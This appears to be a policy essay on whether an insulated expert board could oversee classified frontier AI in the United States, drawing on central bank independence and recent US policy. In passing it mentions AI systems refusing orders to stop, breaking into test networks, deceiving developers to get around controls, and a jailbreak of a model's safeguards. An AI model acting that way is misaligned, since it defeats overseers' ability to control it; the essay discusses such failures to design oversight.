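# Independent expert boards as overseers of classified frontier AI systems

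## What is secret about frontier AI, and who checks it now

An independent expert board is a small group of specialists who decide jointly, usually by vote, on a matter that elected officials have agreed not to manage day to day. Central banks set interest rates this way. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has suggested such a board for the artificial intelligence that US military and intelligence agencies use in secret. Patel (2025) calls the idea critical in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book. The hardest cases for such a board would be frontier systems, the most capable current models, which a handful of companies build at great expense. A frontier system counts as classified when a government order makes the model, its use or its test results secret. Its operator is the agency or company that builds or runs it.

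Political scientists call a public body insulated when elected officials cannot direct its day-to-day decisions, although they may still choose its members, fund it and rewrite the law it works under. Unlike central bankers, who need no permission to see inflation figures, members of a board for secret AI would need security clearances to see classified information. The executive branch grants these clearances and can withdraw them, which is awkward because in the United States it also runs many of the systems the board would inspect.

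### Three kinds of secrecy

Military and intelligence agencies run some frontier models on classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on such networks. US classification has three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and at Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more sensitive networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the companies were still settling their contracts. An outsider can therefore learn that OpenAI's technology is going onto these networks, but not what officers ask it to do there or how often it gets the answer wrong, because that information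 is classified.

Other models are ordinary commercial products, but the government's assessment of them is secret. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has had orders to help build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. A bank may use a model without knowing its score or what the test measured.

Companies also keep models to themselves, sometimes for months before release. Trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements protect these models, which no classification order covers. When a developer shows an unreleased model to the US government under the new scheme, officials also take on nondisclosure duties and must protect the company's intellectual property.

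One model can pass through all of these conditions. A company trains it without telling anyone, then lends it to the government for examination. The NSA scores it in secret, the company sells it to the public, and the Pentagon installs a copy on a classified network. A board whose authority began only at the last step would lack much of what it needed. Patel, who co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports Deeks's warning that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a national security model, especially when a private contractor trained it. In that case, commercial secrecy obstructs the review of military use even when the reviewer has every government clearance.

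### The double black box

In her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, Deeks uses the title phrase to describe opaque software inside a secret institution. The inner box is the model, whose users, and generally even its programmers, cannot follow how it reached a recommendation. The outer box is national security decision-making, which classification hides from almost everyone. Either box is a problem on its own. A court can still hear expert witnesses about an opaque model that a bank uses in public, and a cleared inspector can still read a secret memorandum and follow its reasoning. But an inspector who gains access to a secret AI system may find a recommendation with no reasoning to follow.

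Deeks divides oversight into four tasks, and AI makes each one harder. To establish whether an action was lawful, an overseer now needs to know whether the use of a particular AI tool complied with the law. Judging whether a policy was a good choice means judging the predictions behind it. If the policy went wrong, the overseer has to decide who is at fault, and the commander, the procurement office or the developer may be responsible for a serious algorithmic error. The government must also give reasons for what it does, and it can now withhold them on the grounds that they are classified or that nobody can extract them from the machine.

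The usual checks were weak before AI. Courts largely defer to the executive on national security. Congress has few staff and limited expertise. A more basic problem, according to Patel's review, is that members may not know what caused an AI-guided weapon to fail, or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Journalists depend on official statements and on sources who take risks by talking. Ordinary audits, such as those by an agency's inspector general, compare records with rules, but a model leaves no record of its reasons that an auditor can simply read.

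Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk AI, much as it does for covert action and the use of military force. Patel supports reporting but sees a problem with the analogy. A covert operation is a discrete event that an agency can report to Congress. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock, so someone has to decide which of its many outputs to report.

Deeks also looks to less traditional checks, including foreign allies and the technology companies. Patel doubted that the companies would restrain anyone, and the events of 2026 support her view. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's May agreements followed a major contract dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over ethical limits on the use of AI in warfare and national surveillance. Anthropic was not among the eight companies in those agreements. The White House's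 *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June presidential memorandum describes a rule that no company may disable, degrade or modify a system that US forces depend on without prior approval. The rule has a fair military reason, since no commander wants a supplier to switch off a system during an operation, but it also removes the strongest means of pressure a supplier would have had.

The June memorandum replaced one from October 2024. Patel notes that the earlier document required agencies to compile yearly inventories of national security AI with a high impact on rights and safety. It also required their AI oversight staff to report each year, with a public version as far as practicable. In its summary of the replacement, the White House promises an annual review of guidance and a chain of command running from the people through the president to the soldier, but it lists no inventory. Accountability,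 in the sense that matters for a board, is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. A chain of command provides that inside the executive branch, where a general can end a colonel's career, but it does much less for people outside, who see neither the decision nor the explanation.

Testers can learn something about a model's behavior without understanding its internal workings. For example, they can give it a thousand tasks and count how often it breaks into a test network or refuses an order to stop. Testing is the best available substitute for explanation, so it matters a great deal who runs the tests and who hears the results.

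### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which contains the main US rules on the subject. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a two-part scheme.

The first part is a classified process for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting several other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The second part is a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government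 access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may help the government choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also includes the customary clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

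For companies, only handing over access is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, says in Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA applies the label whether or not a company agrees, using a test the company can neither see nor contest. The NSA director thus both sets the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider has the standing to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities act as assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

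The administration had legal reasons to keep the scheme voluntary. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration lacked the authority to make developers submit frontier models for vetting. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which companies deciding whether to volunteer will have noticed. According to the same analysis, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as whether a system follows human values, toward security against attack. In line with that shift, the benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model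 could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous in some other way. Bills before Congress would require testing before some models are released.

Officials finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The White House told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (Nextgov, 2026, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*). The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an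 industry event in August, "We want access to all the models", but did not say which companies were taking part (Defense One, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The civilian testers

The United States has a civilian body that tests frontier models, but it is not insulated from politics. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift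 of emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. Chris Fall took over and in May announced further testing agreements, saying "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" (Insurance Journal, 2026). By June there were reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. Senator Ted Budd raised these reports in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Fall resigned in July, after about three months. Since then the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body, has also served as acting director.

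The centre changed its name again that autumn. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. More consequentially, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) on 12 October relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

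The fullest account since then is *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News. Officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had stopped publishing its research. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which is plausible for an office this small.

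Critics fear capture, the steady shift of an overseer's decisions toward the interests of those it oversees. The year's events do not prove that anyone changed a CAISSI result, but they show that little would have prevented it, since the centre's superiors could remove its director in days and change its reporting line by request. The Associated Press draws a comparison with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public, so drivers who distrust the agency can look at the data themselves.

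The newest institution is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its stated task is to coordinate federal efforts so that the country keeps its lead. A day later, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not specified the force's powers or given any details of oversight. By November the White House said that the force was formally established and that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology council. The force may well improve coordination,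 but it is a poor candidate for overseer because two of its four members come from the intelligence and defence establishments that use these systems in secret.

### Believing what one cannot check

Suppose Congress created an independent expert board with security clearances, and the board reviewed a classified AI system and announced that it was safe enough to use. What would make that judgment credible to people who cannot see the evidence?

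Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the system has a serious fault. If the board passes 95 per cent of sound systems and only 10 per cent of faulty ones, its announcement of a pass lowers the outsider's estimate to about 2.6 per cent. If political pressure or poor access leads the board to also pass 90 per cent of faulty systems, the same announcement lowers the estimate only to about 19 per cent, and the outsider has learned almost nothing.

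The two boards differ only in how often they would pass a faulty system, and secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing that rate. They have to infer it from what they can observe, such as whether a president could dismiss the members after an unwelcome finding, or whether the board has ever failed a system that its government wanted to use. Outsiders may not believe a trustworthy board if everything that would justify believing it is also classified.

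## Deciding whether the job suits an insulated board

When a board is insulated from politics, voters can no longer change its decisions by changing the government. Many democracies accept that drawback for their central banks, mainly because they doubt that a government will keep a promise about inflation when an election is near. Insulating a board that oversees classified AI needs a similarly strong reason. Without one, officials could ask experts for advice and make the decisions themselves.

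### Why governments tie their own hands

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, treat the problem as a game between a government and the public. A government can gain from inflation that people did not expect, because unemployment falls for a while and the real value of public debt shrinks. With US public debt at around $1 trillion in 1981, they calculated, each percentage point of surprise inflation cut the debt's real value by about $10 billion. But inflation also does harm, which grows faster than the inflation rate. A simple version of their equation combines the two effects:

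loss = ½π² − λ(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation in per cent, πᵉ is the rate people expected, and λ is the value the government places on each point of surprise inflation. Let λ be 4. A government that chooses afresh each year takes expectations as given. One more point of inflation then lowers its loss by 4 through the second term and raises it by roughly π through the first, so it chooses 4 per cent inflation whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent. The country gets 4 per cent inflation, no extra output and a loss of 8.

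| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government chooses freely each year | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| Government makes a binding promise of zero | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Government breaks a promise that people believed | 0% | 4% | −8 |

A binding promise of zero inflation removes the whole loss. If the promise isn't binding, the government does best by breaking it once people believe it, as the last row shows. The public knows this, so it ignores the promise and the loss goes back to 8.

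Concern for its reputation restrains a government to some extent. Suppose people respond to a broken promise by expecting 4 per cent inflation for the following year. A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation then gains 8 now and loses 8 a year later. If it values next year at 90 per cent of this year, the later loss counts as only 7.2, so it still breaks the promise. The lowest inflation it could promise and still keep its word is about 0.2 per cent. If it values next year at only half of this year, which is plausible shortly before an election, that figure rises to about 1.3 per cent.

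Another remedy is delegation, which *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) traces to the economist Kenneth Rogoff. In 1985 he proposed that governments hand monetary policy to someone who cares more about stable prices than society does. In the example above, a central banker who values a point of surprise at 1 instead of 4 would have less to gain from breaking the promise, so would choose 1 per cent inflation, and society's loss would fall from 8 to 0.5.

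### The same temptation with a secret AI system

The AI counterpart is a promise that no agency will use a frontier system until it has passed its tests. This promise is easy to keep when there is little pressure to deploy. But if intelligence suggests that a rival power is months away from fielding a similar system, delay may seem more dangerous than an undiscovered fault, giving even officials who made the promise in good faith a reason to break it.

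As with inflation, people can anticipate that the promise will be broken, so it can lose much of its value before anyone breaks it. An operator that expects a waiver has less reason to spend money preparing for the tests. A foreign government deciding whether to slow its own programme has little reason to believe the promise.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. In Barro and Gordon's model, the government worries about its reputation because the public sees the inflation rate. When an agency waives a test on a classified network, hardly anyone outside finds out, so the waiver doesn't hurt its reputation the following year. Classified AI therefore needs outside enforcement more than monetary policy does. This argument is based on incentives, though, and nobody outside can say how often agencies have waived such tests.

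The analogy breaks down because a military advantage, unlike the gains from cheating in the inflation model, does not disappear once people anticipate it. A government that binds itself on inflation gives up nothing it could have kept. But if the rival really is close, using the system early may be worth the risk.

Suppose the expected harm from skipping the tests is 5, and early use is worth 8 if the rival is about to field its system and nothing if the alarm is false. Skipping the tests then makes sense only if the alarm has a better than 62.5 per cent chance of being right. If only three alarms in ten are right, officials who act on all of them gain 2.4 on average and lose 5. An unbreakable promise never to skip the tests would prevent that, but it would also give up a net benefit of 3 each time the alarm was real. The best arrangement would have someone other than the operator judge the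 alarm. AI specialists on a testing board are not obviously the right people, since the judgment depends on intelligence about a foreign programme.

Foreign rivals also differ from the public in the inflation model, where workers and firms benefit when their central bank keeps its word. A rival may use the delay to catch up.

### How well independence has worked for central banks

The classic evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its inflation averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control made little measurable difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates, which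 led some economists to describe independence as almost a free lunch.

A correlation across sixteen countries cannot show that independence caused the low inflation. Berman and McNamara's *Bank on Democracy* (1999) cites the economist Adam Posen's explanation that a politically influential financial sector that dislikes inflation produces both the independent bank and the stable prices. Scholars of Germany likewise credited public hostility to inflation more than the Bundesbank's legal status. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly objects that the studies may have found only the proximate cause of low inflation. It also questions how researchers turned legal provisions into scores, and notes that the samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, in which central banks perform quite differently.

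Later researchers had data on more countries and could follow each one through its reforms. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) uses an index of central bank laws in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. It accounts for inflation's tendency to persist from year to year and uses instrumental variables, a technique for separating a reform's effect from the conditions that prompted it. It estimates that moving from the least independent quarter of the index to the most independent lowers long-run annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 in developing ones, though the effect takes years to appear. The result for developing countries is evidence against Berman and McNamara's claim that the benefit vanished there.

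Legal independence can mean little in practice. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more autonomy in 1995, but this did little to restrain the government's later monetary policy. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) uses the case to illustrate a wider pattern, in which reforms seemed to lower inflation mainly in countries with moderate constraints on their rulers. Well-governed countries had little inflation to reduce, and unconstrained rulers could ignore the new law. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that countries often adopt central bank independence alongside other measures against inflation, so it may not explain all of the improvement.

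They also found some evidence of what they call a seesaw effect. After Colombia and Argentina made their central banks more independent in the early 1990s, inflation fell but government spending rose as a share of the economy. Politicians who had lost one way of rewarding supporters seem to have turned to another. An agency that could no longer waive a test might do the same, for example by relabelling a system so the test did not apply.

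Bolhuis and colleagues studied political interference directly. They examined 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, and used news reports to decide which were politically motivated. After the politically motivated changes, interest rates fell and inflation rose. The amount by which long-term inflation expectations exceeded the target was related to how often politicians interfered with appointments, but not to the bank's legal independence.

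*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to count more than 800 meetings and calls with officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton's administration had 6. A president may call the Fed for advice in a recession, so the count alone does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore built his statistical model around late 1971, when Nixon wanted re-election and pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to ease policy. He estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises the price level by about 7 per cent over the following decade, and finds little sign that output rises.

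Drechsel's method defines pressure partly by a rise in prices, so the direction of the effect is to some extent assumed, and the findings are its size and persistence. Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, objected to an earlier version on the grounds that many other things pushed up prices in the 1970s. Two checks in Drechsel's paper bear on this. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave similar results, and a general inflationary shock in 1971, estimated without the record of meetings, raised prices only briefly.

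Bolhuis and colleagues disagree with Drechsel about growth, which in their data picked up after a political appointment. They studied new governors in many countries, while he studied pressure on officials of one central bank, so both results may be right. If political interference does bring a short burst of growth, politicians have a stronger temptation to interfere.

The evidence supports fairly well the view that insulation helps officials resist short-term pressure, provided that politicians respect it. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, reach a broadly similar view of recent research, and add that political pressure often makes central banks change policy. Such pressure is not rare. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* cites a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, about 10 per cent of which faced political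 pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection.

Applying this to secret AI requires some caution. The United States constrains its rulers well in most fields, but courts and Congress are much weaker checks on classified programmes. A board there would work in conditions closer to the middling ones, where reform helped, or possibly the worst ones, where rulers ignored it. It would also lack the protection that central banks get from publicity. Newspapers report a president's quarrel with the Fed, and Drechsel finds that such pressure affects the public's expectations of inflation. The public would not react in this way to pressure on a secret board, because it would not know about it.

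### Blinder's case for delegating more, and the democratic objection

The economist Alan Blinder argued in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) that if insulation from politics improves monetary policy, it might improve other policies too. He had worked on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and then as vice chairman of the Fed. At the White House, he saw debate about a policy's merits soon give way to debate about how it would look, while his colleagues at the Fed argued about the merits and considered it bad manners to bring up party politics.

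Blinder had often defended the Fed's independence by arguing that monetary policy is technical, takes a long time to work and brings pain before benefits. He later realised that the same was true of tax policy, and asked whether Congress should delegate more. He sketched an independent tax authority that would pursue goals set by Congress, such as how far to tax the rich or encourage saving. The authority could either decide limited matters itself or draft a whole tax code for Congress to accept or reject in a single vote. Congress had already used the second method to close military bases, which members could not manage while each was defending a base at home.

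He attached democratic conditions. Elected officials would create the body, set its basic goals, appoint its leaders and keep the power to reverse its decisions in extreme cases. The body would also have to explain itself more openly than the Fed did. He conceded that evidence on policy is rarely conclusive and that experts' political views influence their judgments.

Berman and McNamara drew the opposite conclusion from the same observation. Health care and foreign policy are also complicated and slow to show results, so in their view anyone unwilling to hand those to experts should let voters control monetary policy as well. They also argued that central bank decisions hurt some people more than others, and that those people deserve a say. The diplomat George Kennan had wanted professionals to run foreign policy because public opinion was erratic. Berman and McNamara replied that democracies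 had won their wars, hot and cold, largely because leaders had to answer to the public.

A board overseeing classified AI would take power from the NSA director and military commanders, who already decide these matters out of public view. This weakens the objection that insulated boards take control from voters, which would otherwise be strongest for a secret board because citizens cannot judge decisions they never hear about. Voters would lose much less control than they would to an independent tax authority. The loss would be much greater if the board also decided what the country should use AI for.

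### Tucker's tests applied to secret AI

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for delegation in his book *Unelected Power*. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise alone is not a sufficient reason to delegate, because experts could publish advice and leave politicians to decide. In his view, the best reason to insulate experts is to make a promise credible when most of society supports its aim. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven criteria. He holds that a legislature should give a job to an insulated agency only if the job meets all seven, after wide public debate.

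Of the requirements for an insulated board, the one secret AI most clearly meets is that there be a real commitment problem. Agencies have a strong incentive to promise testing and then skip it, and outsiders would rarely catch them.

Tucker also asks for a goal that the legislature can specify and monitor. "Make military AI safe" would not meet this condition, because two honest legislators could disagree about whether the board had achieved it. "No system enters service until it has passed the listed tests" is much better, because a cleared congressional committee could check each system against the list, though the public could not. Money and Banking describes a milder form of this problem at the Fed, whose work on bank stability is harder to judge than its record on inflation, partly because the information belongs to individual banks.

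Society's preferences should be stable and concern a major social cost. Few people want their government to field a weapon it cannot control, so the preference for some testing is probably settled. Preferences about how much delay to accept for how much safety seem less stable, given the recent shift in federal policy from safety toward security. Tucker's example of delegation gone too far is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator with unusual budgetary independence in a field where the parties disagree. After the 2016 election, the president's budget director took over as its acting head and changed its course sharply. An AI board with a contested purpose could face similar treatment.

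He also rules out large choices about values, about who gains and loses, or about the balance of political power. Whether a model obeys an order to stop is mostly a technical question, but whether an agency should use it to search citizens' messages is a question of values, even if understanding the system takes a lot of technical knowledge. A board that could halt a weapon during a war would also hold considerable political power.

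Three other criteria get less attention but are hard for a secret board to meet. First, the agency's tools must be likely to work, and outside experts must be able to judge them. AI testing is a young field, a model may pass every test and still fail in use, and few of the many outside specialists can see classified results. Second, the legislature must be able to oversee the agency, but Congress has little technical staff to do so. Third, society must be able to reward the agency's leaders with esteem, since that ties them to their goal. A central banker who defeats inflation becomes famous, but a board member who stops a dangerous system in secret may get no credit, while angry officials inside the government will know whom to blame.

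Slides by Tucker (2023), also titled *Unelected Power*, distinguish jobs that fail the criteria but could meet them after changes from jobs that never could. For instance, Congress could write a clearer goal or hire technical staff for its committees. But it cannot turn a moral choice into a technical one, and in Tucker's scheme it is sensible to keep such choices under political control.

### Gadinis's case against an AI agency

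In September, the law professor Gadinis (2026) argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the United States can no longer create an independent AI regulator. He reads the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. On that reading, if an agency were built to restrain the government's use of AI, the president could fire its leaders at will. The agency would appear independent, and people might trust it for that reason.

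Gadinis would start from what companies already do. The major laboratories publish safety frameworks, and outsiders have begun to test models before release. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four laboratories for a month this spring, and Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and published the result. He thinks the industry still lacks an independent body to write a common standard and auditors to check that each laboratory follows it.

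His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for a quarter of a century it operated like a club. The US securities regulator refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that paid for it, and its members became full-time and left their firms. A group of public regulators later gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

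Private auditing is a serious alternative for commercial AI, and it avoids the danger of one president controlling both the standard and the inspector. It works less well when the government operates the system. An audit of OpenAI could establish how the company trained and tested a model, but would not reveal what an intelligence agency did with its copy. A private auditor would need clearances from the executive branch and permission to enter its networks, and could lose both after an unwelcome finding.

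Public power also mattered in the accounting case, where the profession reformed itself because a regulator could withhold something it wanted. Congress might do the same by refusing to fund systems that no independent auditor had examined, but it would again need someone with access to tell it whether the audit was any good. Accountants also check figures against well-established conventions, while nobody yet knows which steps are enough to make an AI model safe. A laboratory could therefore follow every step of an AI standard and still produce a dangerous model.

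Gadinis is more convincing when he warns against trusting structure. OpenAI set up a non-profit board as a check on its chief executive, and by his account it "dissolved on contact with him". A government board could fail in the same way, whatever its statute said. His legal conclusion matters less if the board's main power is to investigate and report to Congress, since a president who dismissed its members would at least draw attention to the finding. The standard-setters he describes could also help such a board. If an independent body wrote the unclassified part of the tests, outside experts could criticise the method without seeing the results.

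### Which parts of the job to delegate

Tucker's criteria give different answers for different parts of the work, so Congress should divide the job before deciding who does it.

| Task | Main consideration | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a system has passed tests fixed in advance | Clear goal and strong temptation to cheat | The board |
| Investigating failures and reporting them to cleared members of Congress | Operators have reason to hide mistakes | The board |
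| Setting the pass mark | Technical work that rests on a choice about acceptable risk | Congress sets the risk, the board designs the tests |
| Using an untested system in an emergency | Depends on foreign intelligence and national priorities | Elected officials, on the record |
| Permitting AI for surveillance or lethal force | A choice about values | Elected officials, with advice from the board |

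The required level of safety is the hardest part to set. Money and Banking mentions Tucker's suggestion that legislators set a limit on how often financial crises should be expected and leave regulators to work out the rules. Congress could likewise state, for example, the yearly chance of a serious accident it would tolerate from a class of AI systems, but no one can yet measure that chance well enough to hold a board to it. For now, Congress would have to name the failures it most wants to prevent, such as a model that does not stop when ordered to, and require the board to publish as much as it safely can about how it tests for them.

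## Setting the mandate and powers

A mandate states in law what a body must achieve and what it may do. Once Congress has named the failures that a board for classified AI must prevent, it still has to decide how exact the board's goal should be and what the board can do when an operator falls short. Central banks are a precedent for the goal, since they have long worked to goals that others set. The closest precedent for the powers is a small board that has reviewed safety at American nuclear weapons plants since 1989.

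### Who chooses the goal

In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank with goal independence chooses its own aim, such as how much inflation to accept. A bank with only instrument independence has its aim set by others but chooses how to pursue it, mainly through the interest rate.

The Bank of England has instrument independence. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury tells the Bank in writing, at least once a year, what counts as price stability. The current target is 2 per cent annual inflation, measured by the consumer price index. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it. When inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, anyone could see that the Bank had missed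 its target by about nine points. People disagreed only about whether to blame energy prices or the Bank's slow response.

Congress gave the Federal Reserve a looser mandate in a 1977 law, which requires it to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates but sets no number for any of them. The Fed chose a 2 per cent inflation target in 2012. In 2020 it reinterpreted the target as an average over time, which let it tolerate higher inflation after years of low inflation, and in 2025 it dropped that approach. When prices rose quickly in 2021 and the Fed kept interest rates near zero until March 2022, critics and defenders could therefore disagree about both what it was supposed to do and how well it had done it.

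Few people can judge the work of a secret board, so it needs a more exact goal than a central bank does. A list of required tests suits it better than a general duty to keep AI safe. However, a legislature that writes an exact target has to foresee what will matter, whereas the Fed's loose goal let it put jobs first in the slump of 2020 without asking Congress for a new mandate.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. Congress, is an example of a broad aim in AI law. Under the July text from the House of Representatives, licensed private auditors would judge whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $1 billion a year and could cause an accident costing $100 billion. The model passes if the yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, an expected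 loss of $100 million, but fails if the chance is 1 in 50, an expected loss of $2 billion. Without reliable estimates of such chances, it would be hard to show that an auditor had decided wrongly.

### What a target for secret AI could be

Congress could set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability above which a system needs the board's attention. The classified federal test of hacking ability works this way; the Treasury will help lead it, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*. A threshold lets an overseer act before anything goes wrong, but it is a poor guide to whether an agency should use a system. The same model might be safe for summarising documents but dangerous with access to a weapons network.

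Congress could instead require the operator to submit a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, in response to the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. An agency that wanted to use a model to plan supply flights might have to show that the model could not reach other networks and that officers could shut it down within a minute. Congress would list the questions, and the board would decide whether the agency's evidence answered them. Unlike a fixed test, a safety case can cover a kind of system that Congress had not foreseen when it wrote the law.

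An operator can write a bad safety case, and a reviewer can approve it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, was full of errors and had missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for so long, and the independent adviser had approved their work without checking it properly. A classified safety case for an AI system would have even fewer readers, so the board would need to rerun some of the operator's tests itself.

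Serious accidents are too rare for a limit on incidents to measure performance, although such a limit looks more objective. Suppose Congress tolerates one serious accident a year for every hundred systems, and ten systems run for a year without one. If the true accident rate were ten times the limit, the chance of a year without a serious accident would still be 37 per cent.

Near misses are more useful than harmful incidents because there are more of them. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one requires harm to have occurred. The others are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The board should not punish an operator for exceeding a limit on such reports, since the easiest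 way to stay under the limit is to report less. It would do better to investigate each report and penalise only concealment.

Congress could use a capability threshold to decide which systems the board examines, and a safety case to decide which of them may enter service. The board could then use reports of near misses to find bad arguments it had accepted.

### Keeping a threshold up to date

A fixed capability threshold quickly becomes outdated. METR, the non-profit evaluator, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. METR's best result for a public model was about 27 hours. If Congress set the threshold at that level and the trend continued, the best models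 would reach about 270 hours a year later, and many ordinary models would exceed the threshold. The board would have to examine far more systems than it had planned for, including many that were no longer unusually capable.

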